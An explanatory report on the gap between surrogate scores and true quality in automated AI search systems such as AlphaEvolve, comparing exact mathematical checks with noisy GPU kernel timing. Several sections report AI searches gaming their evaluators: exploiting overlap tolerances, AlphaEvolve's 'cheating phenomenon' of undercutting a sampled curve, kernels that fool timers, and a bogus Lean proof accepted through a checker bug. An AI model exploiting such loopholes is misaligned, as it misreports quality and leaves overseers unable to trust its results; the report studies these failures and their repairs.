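# Surrogate evaluators and golden metrics: why the gap widens when scores come from measurement

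## What are a surrogate evaluator and a golden metric?

A surrogate evaluator is the scoring procedure that an automated search system uses to decide which candidates to keep. A golden metric is the quality that the people running the search want, or the most faithful measurement of it they can practically make. A growing family of AI systems searches for new programs, mathematical constructions and engineering designs by generating thousands of attempts and keeping whichever score best. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that rewrites programs to raise a user-supplied score, is a prominent example. The distinction matters because only the score guides these systems, so when it differs from the wanted quality, the search favors high scores over that quality. Many researchers expect this gap to be wider when the score comes from running something on hardware, data or a simulator than when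 it comes from a mathematical check.

### One turn of the search loop

*Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced SimpleTES, a search system that keeps a history of candidates and their scores. At each turn, it picks useful entries from the history, puts them in a prompt and asks a language model for one or more new candidates. It then runs the evaluator on each new candidate and adds the best one to the history. In the public code, this cycle repeats until the allotted evaluator calls run out.

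Most systems sometimes build on weaker candidates instead of the winner, because a mediocre program may contain an idea worth developing. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) draw each starting point by a rule that favours high scores but can still pick low ones. They also retrain the language model on the scores as the search proceeds. *Organon* (2026) describes the same steps in evolutionary terms: choosing which candidates to develop is parent selection, producing new ones from them is variation, and choosing which to keep is population management.

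In all these systems, the score influences which candidates get extended and determines which one is returned at the end. A candidate's quality affects the loop only through the evaluator. Yuksekgonul and colleagues even define a discovery as a candidate whose score exceeds the best score known so far.

The score also has to be quick and inexpensive to produce. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 rounds of 512 attempts on a problem, or 25,600 candidates, for around $500 in model costs. Judging each candidate for ten minutes would take a person about 4,300 hours, more than two working years. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, therefore rules out human judging and recommends automatic evaluations of roughly ten minutes or less. For objectives that take more time or compute to evaluate, it suggests running a check on every candidate and the full evaluation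 only on promising ones. According to the guide, many deployments use a fast method to drive the search and a more demanding one to confirm the winners.

### Circles in a square, and a stopwatch

Two tasks will serve as running examples. In circle packing, the aim is to place 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A packing consists of 78 numbers, the centre coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ of each circle. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives the conditions in full. A circle lies inside the square if rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least rᵢ + rⱼ.

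A computer can easily check all 325 pairs among 26 circles. A valid packing scores the sum of its radii, and an invalid one scores 0. The evaluator in *EvoAlloc* (2026) is deterministic, so the same packing always gets the same score. Recent improvements have been very small. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) gives the best value before AlphaEvolve as 2.634. AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve, another search system built on language models, reached 2.63598.

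The other task is to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor. Yuksekgonul and colleagues searched for a faster kernel for TriMul, a triangular matrix multiplication at the core of the protein-structure system AlphaFold. GPUMODE, an open community of kernel programmers, had already held a competition on it. A kernel that fails the correctness checks or takes too long scores 0. Otherwise, its score rises as its average running time over a fixed set of input shapes falls.

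A timer measures that running time. For example, AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* describes a routine that runs the kernel 10 times to warm up, times the next 100 runs together and divides the total by 100. On Nvidia's H100 processor, the best kernel from the search took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

### The gap

A candidate x has a surrogate score V(x) and a true quality q(x). The gap is V(x) − q(x), with both on the same scale. Suppose timing during the search shows a new kernel running 1.30 times as fast as the old one, while careful timing in the setting where people will use it shows 1.18. The gap is then 0.12, which is how much the surrogate overstates the kernel's quality.

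Rearranging the definition gives V(x) = q(x) + gap. A candidate can therefore rank higher by being better or by having a larger gap, and we can't tell which from V(x) alone. If the gap were the same for every candidate, it would not affect the ranking. When the gap varies between candidates, choosing the highest V(x) tends to favour those whose scores are too high. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a proxy misspecifies the objective whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of the outputs.

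Published definitions of the gap treat its sign differently. Wang and colleagues subtract the proxy from the true objective, so their gap is negative when the gap in this report is positive. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) takes the absolute value, which treats overstatement and understatement alike. The sign matters in search because candidates that the evaluator underrates mostly drop out, so the errors that remain at the end are mostly overstatements.

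Akhbari's vocabulary is useful in a different way because it separates the evaluator from true quality, q. Akhbari, a researcher at Amazon, describes a research system by eight components, including its agents, the operations they can use, their shared state and the evaluator. True quality belongs to a separate description of the problem. The evaluator is therefore a design choice, like the number of agents, while q is part of what the system is for.

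In this scheme q may have several dimensions, such as correctness, novelty and cost, and a further function collapses them into one number for ranking. (Akhbari uses x for the task and y for the solution, and writes e for the evaluator.) The evaluator has four properties:

- its metric type, a single number or several;
- its mechanism, which may be program code, a language model acting as judge, a human or a simulator;
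- its integrity, meaning the protections that keep the score close to true quality;
- its variance, meaning how many repeat runs stand behind a score and how wide the resulting confidence interval is.

Because of this separation, a higher reported score may reflect better search or an evaluator with exploitable faults, and one cannot tell which from a leaderboard. Akhbari applies this to the common complaint that automated research systems lack "taste". Generative taste is the rate at which a system proposes novel work before anything is scored. Evaluative taste concerns the gap between score and quality. A stronger generator does not fix a bad evaluator, and harder search can widen the gap, because the top candidate is more likely to be there through an error when more candidates are ranked. Akhbari calls this effect the "overfitting tax".

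Akhbari also holds that q is uncomputable in general, "a target we design toward rather than a quantity we can measure". Taken strictly, this means the gap is uncomputable too, because calculating it requires q. But the claim is too strong for some problems. If the only goal of a circle packing is a large sum of radii, the evaluator computes q(x) directly and the gap is zero, apart from rounding error. For a kernel, the evaluator cannot compute q(x) directly, and "golden" has two meanings.

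### Two senses of "golden"

In one sense, the golden metric is the ideal itself, whether or not anyone can compute it. Ye and colleagues lean toward this sense when they contrast a surrogate that the search can query with a golden metric that is often unavailable. Akhbari gives the extreme example of a system whose task is to build a more capable successor to itself. The successor's true quality is how much better it is at producing its own successor, which can only be known after a long time.

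In the other sense, the golden metric is the best measurement available, such as a longer run, a larger set of test cases or an official benchmark. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an earlier study of language-model training, used "gold score" in this way. Its gold scores came from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. This model took the place of human judges, and smaller reward models served as the proxies.

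A golden metric in this practical sense is itself a surrogate for the ideal, so there can be several layers of surrogates, as there were for the TriMul kernel. During the search, Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed candidates on rented H100 processors. They then submitted the winner to GPUMODE's official leaderboard, which is golden in the practical sense. The H100 timings were a good surrogate for the leaderboard. The kernel also beat the best human entry on the older A100 processor, at 2,198 microseconds against 4,532, although the search had never timed anything on an A100.

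But a kernel's leaderboard timing doesn't fully capture how useful it is in practice. The GPUMODE organisers who reviewed the code noted that it stores intermediate values in a 16-bit number format. The competition's tolerances allow this, but the organisers warned that it could still cause numerical instability in full workloads. The whole gap therefore includes the gap between the search's timing and the leaderboard's, and the gap between the leaderboard's timing and usefulness in practice. Only the first has been measured, and it can be small even when the second is large. When the ideal can't be measured, any measured gap is a gap to a golden metric in the practical sense.

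The same procedure can be a golden metric in one comparison and a surrogate in another. Google Cloud's guide suggests scoring subjective qualities by having an expert repeatedly pick the better of two outputs, then fitting a statistical model to those choices and using it to produce the score. The expert's choices are the golden metric for the fitted model, but they are also a surrogate for whatever makes an output good.

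An expensive measurement is not necessarily a golden metric, since a test that misses the same errors as the surrogate adds little, however expensive it is. *Scaling Science* (2026) also calls for independence, saying that any change to an evaluator should rest on independent experimental evidence rather than agreement within the loop that generated and scored the candidates.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and overfitting

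People worried about turning scores into targets before any of these systems existed. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) traces the idea from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin, who reformulated it, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. The idea is now known as Goodhart's law, usually in Strathern's version, which says that a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target.

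As a law this is loose, since measures fail as targets for several reasons. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises them:

- Regressional: the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone.
- Extremal: optimization pushes candidates outside the range in which the correlation held.
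- Causal: measure and goal go together without the measure producing the goal. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- Adversarial: whatever is under evaluation actively manipulates the measure.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, which describes how likely very large errors are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. In a search loop, rare but very large errors in V(x) therefore matter at least as much as typical ones.

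Reward hacking means raising the surrogate score in a way that does not raise the golden metric. For example, a kernel might return a stored answer instead of computing one. Wang and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the true objective gets worse as the proxy improves, while some other studies count any divergence, intended or not. Rates of reward hacking are therefore hard to compare across studies.

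Overfitting means fitting the cases used for scoring so closely that the gain does not carry over to new ones. It can happen without any cheating. A kernel tuned to the competition's fixed input shapes really does run faster on those shapes, but it may still be slow on others.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a search loop overfitting in this way. The experiment compared language-model agents that refine their work in a loop against repeated independent attempts. The loops did better on the proxy score, but the independent attempts did about as well on a fuller held-out evaluation. Within one run, the score on the fuller evaluation rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699, while the proxy score kept rising.

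## How does checking a mathematical object differ from measuring a running program?

The circle packing's score is calculated from its coordinates and radii alone. The TriMul kernel's score also depends on the graphics processor that ran it, including how warm the chip was and what it had just been running. The table below ranks seven kinds of evaluator roughly by rigidity, meaning how far the verdict depends only on the candidate.

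| Evaluator | What it checks | What it assumes | Same answer on a second run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | The checker is sound and the formal statement is the intended one | Yes |
| Exact arithmetic | Stated conditions, in whole numbers or fractions | The conditions capture the problem | Yes |
| Floating-point check | The conditions, up to a small tolerance | Errors within the tolerance don't matter | Usually, though last digits can vary between machines |
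| Finite test suite | Behaviour on chosen cases | Those cases represent the rest | Yes, if program and tests are deterministic |
| Simulator | Behaviour in a model of the world | The model resembles the world where it matters | Yes, with a fixed random seed |
| Timing on hardware | Elapsed time on one machine | Machine and inputs resemble those in real use | No |
| Full training run or physical experiment | The outcome of a complete trial | The trial's conditions resemble those in real use | No |

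### What each kind takes for granted

A proof checker, such as Lean's core, checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of inference. Exact arithmetic can similarly settle questions about constructed objects. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) cites the case of a counterexample, which a program can test directly for the claimed properties.

Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers to about 16 digits, so two circles that just touch may appear to overlap. Evaluators therefore often allow a tolerance, and a search can use it up. If a packing checker ignores violations of up to t, enlarging all 26 radii by t/2 adds 13t to the score. With t = 0.0001 that is 0.0013, about ten times the margin by which ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve. Kernel checks need tolerances too. *KernelBand* (2025), a system for optimizing kernels, accepts an output when

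|output − reference| ≤ 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ × |reference|.

If the correct value is 10, the kernel may be off by 0.0011.

With a finite test suite, the main worry is whether the tests are right. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. Rerunning a broken test gives the same wrong verdict. A suite's verdicts can also change over time. When Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, revised 28 of its tasks, several that no agent had solved became solvable. The largest gains came where drift, mismatched resources or poor specification had caused the failures.

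Full training runs vary even when nobody changes anything. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), which uses small training runs to predict the results of large ones, has an "A/A noise floor" for this reason. An A/A comparison is between two runs with the same setup, so any difference in their results is noise. The method tests its ranking of ideas only on those whose full-scale effect exceeds the floor. It also has to assume that the better of two options at full scale is usually also better in small runs, an assumption that a full run doesn't require.

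For AlphaEvolve users, Google Cloud ties the choice of method to the target:

- If a formula applied to the candidate's output gives the wanted quantity, calculate it directly.
- If the target is the speed or memory use of the code itself, run the code on representative hardware, after checking that it is correct.
- If direct measurement is expensive or noisy and a reliable stand-in exists, compute the stand-in or replay fixed, seeded scenarios.
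- If the candidate produces a model or data pipeline, train it and score it on data it has not seen.

The guide also says the same candidate should always get the same score. A speed test can't strictly meet that requirement, which the guide partly acknowledges by recommending warm-up runs and taking the best of several timings to reduce noise.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) orders checks differently. It sorts them into eight tiers by whether passing the check entails that the claim is true and whether an agent could pass it when the claim is false. Formal verifiers come first, then executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. The lower five tiers are source citations, learned or proxy rewards, human experts, weak signals such as agreement between agents, and a model's opinion of its own work. Most of the research-agent work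 in the survey relies on these lower five.

Their ranking puts physical experiments near the top, while the table above puts them last. An experiment rarely gives exactly the same reading twice, but it is hard to pass one by persuasion. It may also measure something much closer to what people want than a perfectly repeatable simulator does. Rigidity and closeness to the golden metric are separate properties, and a theorem is unusual in having both.

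### Systematic and random error

The gap has two parts. For a candidate x,

V(x) = q(x) + b(x) + ε(x, environment).

If we score the same candidate repeatedly under the same conditions, the average score minus q(x) is the systematic error, b(x). Any one score minus that average is the random error, ε, which averages zero.

The kernel's speed-up was 1.30 in the search's timing and 1.18 in reality. If many repeat timings in the search's set-up average 1.25, then b is 0.07 and ε on the first timing was 0.05. Averaging n independent timings shrinks the typical random error by a factor of √n but doesn't change b, so the average approaches 1.25 instead of 1.18.

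Whether an error belongs to b or ε depends on what counts as "the same conditions". If an evaluator times every candidate on a hot processor, the effect of heat belongs to b. If it times them at random moments, when the processor may be hot or cool, much of the effect moves into ε. Similarly, fixing a simulator's random seed makes ε zero but moves the effect of that seed into b, so a deterministic score can still be wrong by the same amount every time.

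For a proof checker, let V be 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects, and let q be 1 if x is a valid formal proof of the stated theorem and 0 otherwise. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so V = 1 guarantees q = 1. Checking is also a finite mechanical procedure, so given enough time and memory the checker accepts every valid proof written in its language. V and q therefore agree on every candidate, and b is zero. The environment doesn't affect the result either. A hot processor may take longer to check the proof, but the result is the same. This holds only if the goal is a proof of the theorem as stated. The formal statement may mistranslate the question a mathematician had in mind, as Ding and colleagues warn, and the checker cannot detect that error.

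For a timed program, neither ε nor b vanishes, even with a perfect stopwatch. The duration of a run changes with the state of the machine, which produces ε. People want to know how fast the program will be on their own machines and data, which differ from the evaluator's, so b remains.

### One kernel timing, step by step

Suppose the search has just proposed a new TriMul kernel. *KREX* (2026), a system for sharing GPUs between kernel benchmarks, measured how long each step of scoring such a candidate takes. In a representative workload, start-up and compilation took 81% of the median command's 2.6 seconds, the correctness check took 10%, and the timed loop took 8.5%, or 0.22 seconds. Only the timed loop needs the GPU to itself, because it is the only step where interference can change the speed score.

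The evaluator first needs inputs to run the program on. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), which includes a checklist for kernel-writing agents, warns against trusting a gain seen only on the square or power-of-two sizes used in tuning. The values in the matrices also matter. If they make every correct output smaller than 0.0001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes *KernelBand*'s check. Reusing inputs can also change the task. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programming languages, timed code that adds entries to a table. After the first launch the entries were already there, so timing later launches on the same data would have measured a quick lookup instead. These errors recur at every repetition, so they belong to b.

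The evaluator then does warm-up runs, which it doesn't count. In Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, a matrix multiplication took 2,775.5 microseconds on its first call, mostly to load library code, and 22.4 on its second. Slower drifts take more calls to settle. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* found that times on Nvidia's B200 processor were still falling after 50 warm-up calls and were stable by 500. AMD's routine uses 10, which may or may not be enough for its different hardware and tasks.

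Insufficient warm-up distorts a comparison most when it affects one candidate more than another. In *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026), the time to read one matrix drifted by 43% over a series of measurements as the GPU's memory system warmed up. The series went through the matrix sizes in order, so the drift looked like an effect of size. Randomizing the order removed the confusion.

Synchronisation is the next source of error. The main processor launches a kernel by placing it in the GPU's queue and then moves on, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU records only the launch. The evaluator has to wait for the GPU to finish or put time markers into its queue. Waiting also adds error. *What Irregularity Costs* traced a spurious fourfold jump in some timings to the operating system, which took roughly 130 microseconds to wake the waiting program. That delay is 11% of the 1,161 microseconds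 that the winning TriMul kernel took, and several times the running time of a 20-microsecond kernel. The solution was to time several launches together and divide by the number of launches. *KernelFoundry* (2026), an evolutionary search system for kernels, similarly repeats fast kernels until the measured interval is well above the overhead.

Synchronisation mistakes can also make a kernel look faster than it is. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes kernels that run in one GPU queue while the timer measures another, which makes the recorded times too short. A search that rewards speed will keep such a kernel whether the mistake was deliberate or accidental.

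Timings also depend on the cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data. When the evaluator repeats a kernel on the same matrices, some of the data is already in the cache. MLC notes that its own code measures this warm-cache case. *Xe-Forge* (2026), a kernel optimizer for Intel GPUs, clears a 256-megabyte cache before each run. The right choice depends on how the kernel will be used. Timing with a cleared cache understates the kernel's speed if the preceding operation normally leaves its inputs in the cache, and timing with a warm cache overstates it otherwise. The error is likely to differ between kernels, since those that fetch more data have more to gain from a warm cache. This makes it a b(x) that can change the ranking.

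A GPU's clock runs faster when the chip is cool and has power to spare. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports that clock speed typically varies by 5–15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. For comparison, the winning TriMul kernel took 15% less time than the best human entry. *What Irregularity Costs* reports that the clock went from 1,575 to 2,842 megahertz in a single session, enough to make a kernel limited only by computation 1.8 times as fast.

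Engineers deal with changing GPU clock speeds in two ways. The PyTorch profiler runs the GPU under load for about 1.5 seconds, then locks the clock at the median speed observed. *What Irregularity Costs* alternates between the programs being compared, so that a rising clock doesn't give any of them an advantage. Without such precautions, an evaluator that times the old kernel on a cold, slow clock and the new one later will count the clock's speedup as an improvement in the new kernel. *Ask, Don't Equip* adds that a gain should exceed the current noise measured on the GPU in use, since an earlier estimate may no longer apply.

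Other jobs on the same processor compete for memory and computing time. The harness in *What Irregularity Costs* won't start if another process is using much of the GPU's memory. Interference nearly always slows a kernel down, so ε is skewed, with a few very slow runs but no comparably fast ones. *KernelBand* reports the median to limit the influence of the slow runs. Taking the fastest of several timings, as Google Cloud suggests, discards the slow runs, but it also favours any run made when the clock was unusually fast.

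Even if every timing is correct, the evaluator still has to combine them. Suppose the old kernel takes 10 microseconds on a small input and 1,000 on a large one, and the new kernel takes 5 and 1,000. *KernelBand* divides total old time by total new time, which gives a speed-up of 1.005. By default, AMD's evaluator averages the separate speed-ups, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5. Neither result contains any measurement noise, but at least one is badly off for any given user, depending on how often that user runs small inputs.

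### Errors that repeat runs do not reveal

Careful engineers can control most of the factors described above because they know to look for them. In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009) studied two details that hardly anyone had thought to control. They tested whether a compiler's stronger optimization setting, O3, produces faster programs than the ordinary one, O2. They varied the order in which the compiler's output files were joined and the total size of the environment variables, which are text settings that the operating system passes to every program. They changed that size by lengthening a variable that the programs never used.

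Both details changed the measured effect of O3. For the program perlbench, O3 looked anywhere from 7% slower to 8% faster depending on the joining order. For the program lbm, it looked anywhere from 12% slower to 9% faster depending on the size of the environment. Each result was reproducible, with tight confidence intervals across repeated runs, so repeating the test in one set-up would only have made a researcher more confident in a wrong number.

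The team worked out how the environment size could matter. The system loads the environment into memory just before the program's stack, where the program keeps local variables. A longer environment shifts the stack, which changes how the variables line up with the processor's internal structures. When the team fixed the stack's starting address, the effect disappeared for every program except perlbench, which also copies the environment into another part of memory. A larger collection of benchmarks didn't solve the problem. The average speed-up over all 12 programs still varied by 7% between set-ups.

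To remedy this, they randomised the set-up. They measured perlbench in 484 combinations of link order and environment size, and estimated that O3 gave a speed-up of 1.007, plus or minus 0.003. In the decomposition, randomising turns part of b into ε, which averaging can then reduce, but this works only for details that someone has thought to vary.

These were ordinary processors from the 2000s, so the percentages may not hold on a modern GPU. But the mechanism matters for search loops because every edit to a program can move its code and data in memory. A rewrite that doesn't improve the algorithm can therefore run a few per cent faster because of a lucky layout, and the gain will persist when the timing is repeated. The best joining order on one machine was also not the best on another, so the gain may vanish when the program runs on a different machine.

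Set-up matters in the same way for tests of AI agents. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource configurations, with the tasks and the surrounding software unchanged. The strictest configuration killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory or processor allowance, and the loosest set no limit. From the strictest to the loosest, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points and failures caused by infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

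Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase. As resources rose to three times the recommended level, crashes became rarer but success rates stayed within the noise, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The agents were solving tasks by methods that the tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. So the resource limit partly determined which ability the benchmark measured. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks that need less memory, Anthropic found that providing five times the recommended memory changed the score by only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since adopted Anthropic's calibration method and gives agents a flat eight hours per task.

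Scores also vary through random error. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a version of SWE-bench. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The variation persisted at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a language model always choose its most likely next word. One agent's 3-point lead over another could therefore come from ε, different container limits, or a real difference in ability, and a single published score for each agent isn't enough to tell which.

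### One loop, different evaluators

SimpleTES shows how little of this a search loop needs to know. Its designers describe the evaluation budget as roughly

N ≈ C × L × K,

where N is the number of evaluator calls, C the number of chains that explore in parallel, L the number of refinement steps in each chain, and K the number of candidates tried at each step. With 5 chains, 10 steps and 4 candidates per step, the search makes 200 evaluator calls. It also makes 50 local choices, each time keeping the candidate with the highest V(x) out of four. Raising C explores more directions, raising L gives feedback more time to accumulate, and raising K makes the search less likely to commit to a weak candidate, provided that the scores rank the candidates correctly.

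The evaluator only has to return one number, the combined score, which may be a sum of radii or a measure of kernel speed. The interface doesn't require an uncertainty estimate, so the loop can treat a 1% difference between two packings, which is real, the same as a 1% difference between two timings, which may be noise.

Ye and colleagues applied the system to 21 problems in six fields, and the evidence for their main results differs in kind. Anyone can recompute the value of their new constructions for the Erdős minimum overlap problem, a question in combinatorics. Their quantum-circuit method reduced gate overhead by 24.5%. The gate count for each circuit is exact, but the percentage depends on which circuits they sampled. They also made LASSO, a standard statistical method for selecting variables, more than twice as fast. Timing noise is unlikely to explain a gain that large, since ordinary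 clock drift is far smaller. The speedup a user gets still depends on their data and hardware.

The type of evaluator affects how many evaluations should run at once, which SimpleTES lets users choose. Checking more packings in parallel just finishes the search sooner, but kernels timed at the same time on a single GPU would compete with one another, which would change their scores.

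## Can an exact checker still be fooled?

An exact checker can be fooled in three ways. Its code may test an exact condition only approximately, it may test a different condition from the one people care about, or it may have a bug that lets a false result through. Automated mathematics has produced examples of all three since 2025, and each kind needs a different repair.

### A millionth of overlap

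According to *ThetaEvolve*, search systems check circle packings for overlap with different tolerances. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, ignores violations of up to 10⁻⁶, ShinkaEvolve ignores those of up to 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve allows no overlap.

Enlarging every circle to use up a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to each radius and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ to the sum of the radii. Circles at the walls then stick out by only half the tolerance, and a search that also uses the other half can gain about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

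Many published improvements are too large for the checker's tolerance to explain. ShinkaEvolve's lead over AlphaEvolve is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about ninety times what ShinkaEvolve's tolerance could add by enlarging the radii. The software company FICO used a general-purpose solver to beat AlphaEvolve by 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, about four times the gain from a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. For 27 circles, Cognizant (2026) reports beating the previous record by 6.3 × 10⁻⁴.

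Near the top of the 26-circle table, though, the margins are smaller than the error the tolerances allow. The best exactly checked packing has a sum of radii of 2.63598308. ShinkaEvolve's best-known figure is 2.63598328, and *ThetaEvolve* reached 2.6359857 with OpenEvolve's looser check. The three scores rise with the tolerance, which could account for both leads over the exact packing. Shrinking every radius in the *ThetaEvolve* packing by 10⁻⁶ would guarantee that it is valid and reduce its sum to about 2.63596, which is above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 but below the exact record.

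The exact figure comes from Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, who gives each coordinate and radius to 50 decimal places and treats it as an exact fraction. Calculating a distance normally requires a square root, which usually has to be rounded. Agarwal compares squares instead:

(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

Both sides are then fractions, which a program can compare using only whole numbers. There are 325 such conditions for pairs of circles and 104 for the walls, and the packing meets all 429 with no tolerance. Enlarging the radii by 5 × 10⁻⁷ would make the packing fail.

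Some conditions involve logarithms or angles that cannot be written as fractions. Interval arithmetic replaces each such number with a lower and an upper bound and carries both through the calculation. The checker accepts an inequality only if it holds for every value between the bounds. Agarwal used this method to prove that no packing of 26 circles can exceed 2.71692, so the record might still be improved.

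A search can use ordinary rounded arithmetic if a rigorous check follows. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that computes an upper bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. Each version ran for about five hours on one GPU. A separate step then converted the final solution to fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that keeps the bound valid.

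### How AlphaEvolve exploited loose checks

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The paper describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the set-up instead of genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was checking a condition only at sample points when it should hold everywhere.

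A clear example is the problem of finding the fewest triangles a large network can contain at each density of links. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, and the evaluator plotted each as a point, with link density on one axis and triangle density on the other. It joined neighbouring points with straight lines and scored the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But parts of the true curve of minimum triangle density bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points to cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and ended up with a smaller area than the one under the true curve.

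The team noticed because mathematicians had already solved this problem, and their solution showed that the score was impossible. If the problem had still been open, the team could have mistaken the same score for a discovery.

The repair used a known limit on how steep the curve can be. When link density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it rises by at most three times as much. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve can't go above any of these lines, so the area below all of them is at least as large as the area under the true curve. With this score, the search converged to the correct curve.

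Georgiev and colleagues closed other loopholes in different ways:

- In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, nearly parallel cylinders could exploit rounding errors far from the origin. The team required every intersection to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.
- In a search for polygons whose vertices each have four others at equal distances, crowding points together could make unequal distances look equal. The team divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding made the score worse.
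- In a search for points and lines that meet as often as possible, rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a point lies exactly on a line. The team allowed only whole-number points and lines with fractional slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but ruled out some valid arrangements.

Strictness can also lower a valid candidate's score. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner, and the team tried a three-dimensional version. Their evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. It certified a volume of at least 1.81, while the team's best estimate was 1.84, a gap of about −0.03. A conservative evaluator like this may rank two good sofas in the wrong order, but it never overstates a sofa's volume.

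### The right check of the wrong statement

Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the formula is wrong. *ThetaEvolve* describes such an error in AlphaEvolve's results on an inequality about a function's autoconvolution, which combines the function with a reversed copy of itself at every possible shift. The inequality uses the largest absolute value of the autoconvolution, but AlphaEvolve's code took the absolute value of the largest value. If the values are −5, 1 and 2, the code uses 2 instead of 5.

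Lower scores are better here, so the code rewarded functions with large negative values. AlphaEvolve reported 1.4557, an apparent improvement on the earlier human result of 1.4581. Under the formula as stated, both functions score substantially worse than reported. With the corrected formula, the best result in *ThetaEvolve* was 1.4930. The mismatch emerged in an exchange between one of that paper's authors and the mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the 67-problem study.

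A scoring set can also cover fewer cases than the prompt. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangles that can cover an n-by-n grid while leaving one square bare in every row and column. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to find a method for every n, but they scored it only for values of n that are perfect squares. It found optimal tilings for those values, but its results for others were inconsistent.

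Formal proofs carry the same risk. Suppose someone writes the circle-packing conditions in a formal language but forbids overlap only between consecutive circles (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on). A search could then stack the odd-numbered circles in one corner and the even-numbered circles in the opposite corner. The sum of radii would be about 7.6, nearly three times the record. The checker would correctly accept the proof, so someone would have to read the formal statement to catch the error.

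### When the proof checker has a bug

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. People, automated tools and language models may all help build a proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. In principle only the kernel has to be correct, because it should reject any invalid proof that mistakes elsewhere produce.

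This works very well when the theorem is easy to state. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can compare that line with its formal version in minutes. The proof is much harder to read. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) remarks on the "vast size" of the proof by Anthropic's model Claude. But a reader who only wants to know that the theorem is true doesn't have to follow the proof once a sound kernel has accepted it. Passing the check is then nearly the whole goal, although mathematicians may also want a proof they can learn from.

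Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, produced a tiny, meaningless "proof" of the same theorem, and Lean 4.33.1 marked it as correct. The bug was in a function outside the kernel that extracts pieces of text. The researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers patched it in the next version.

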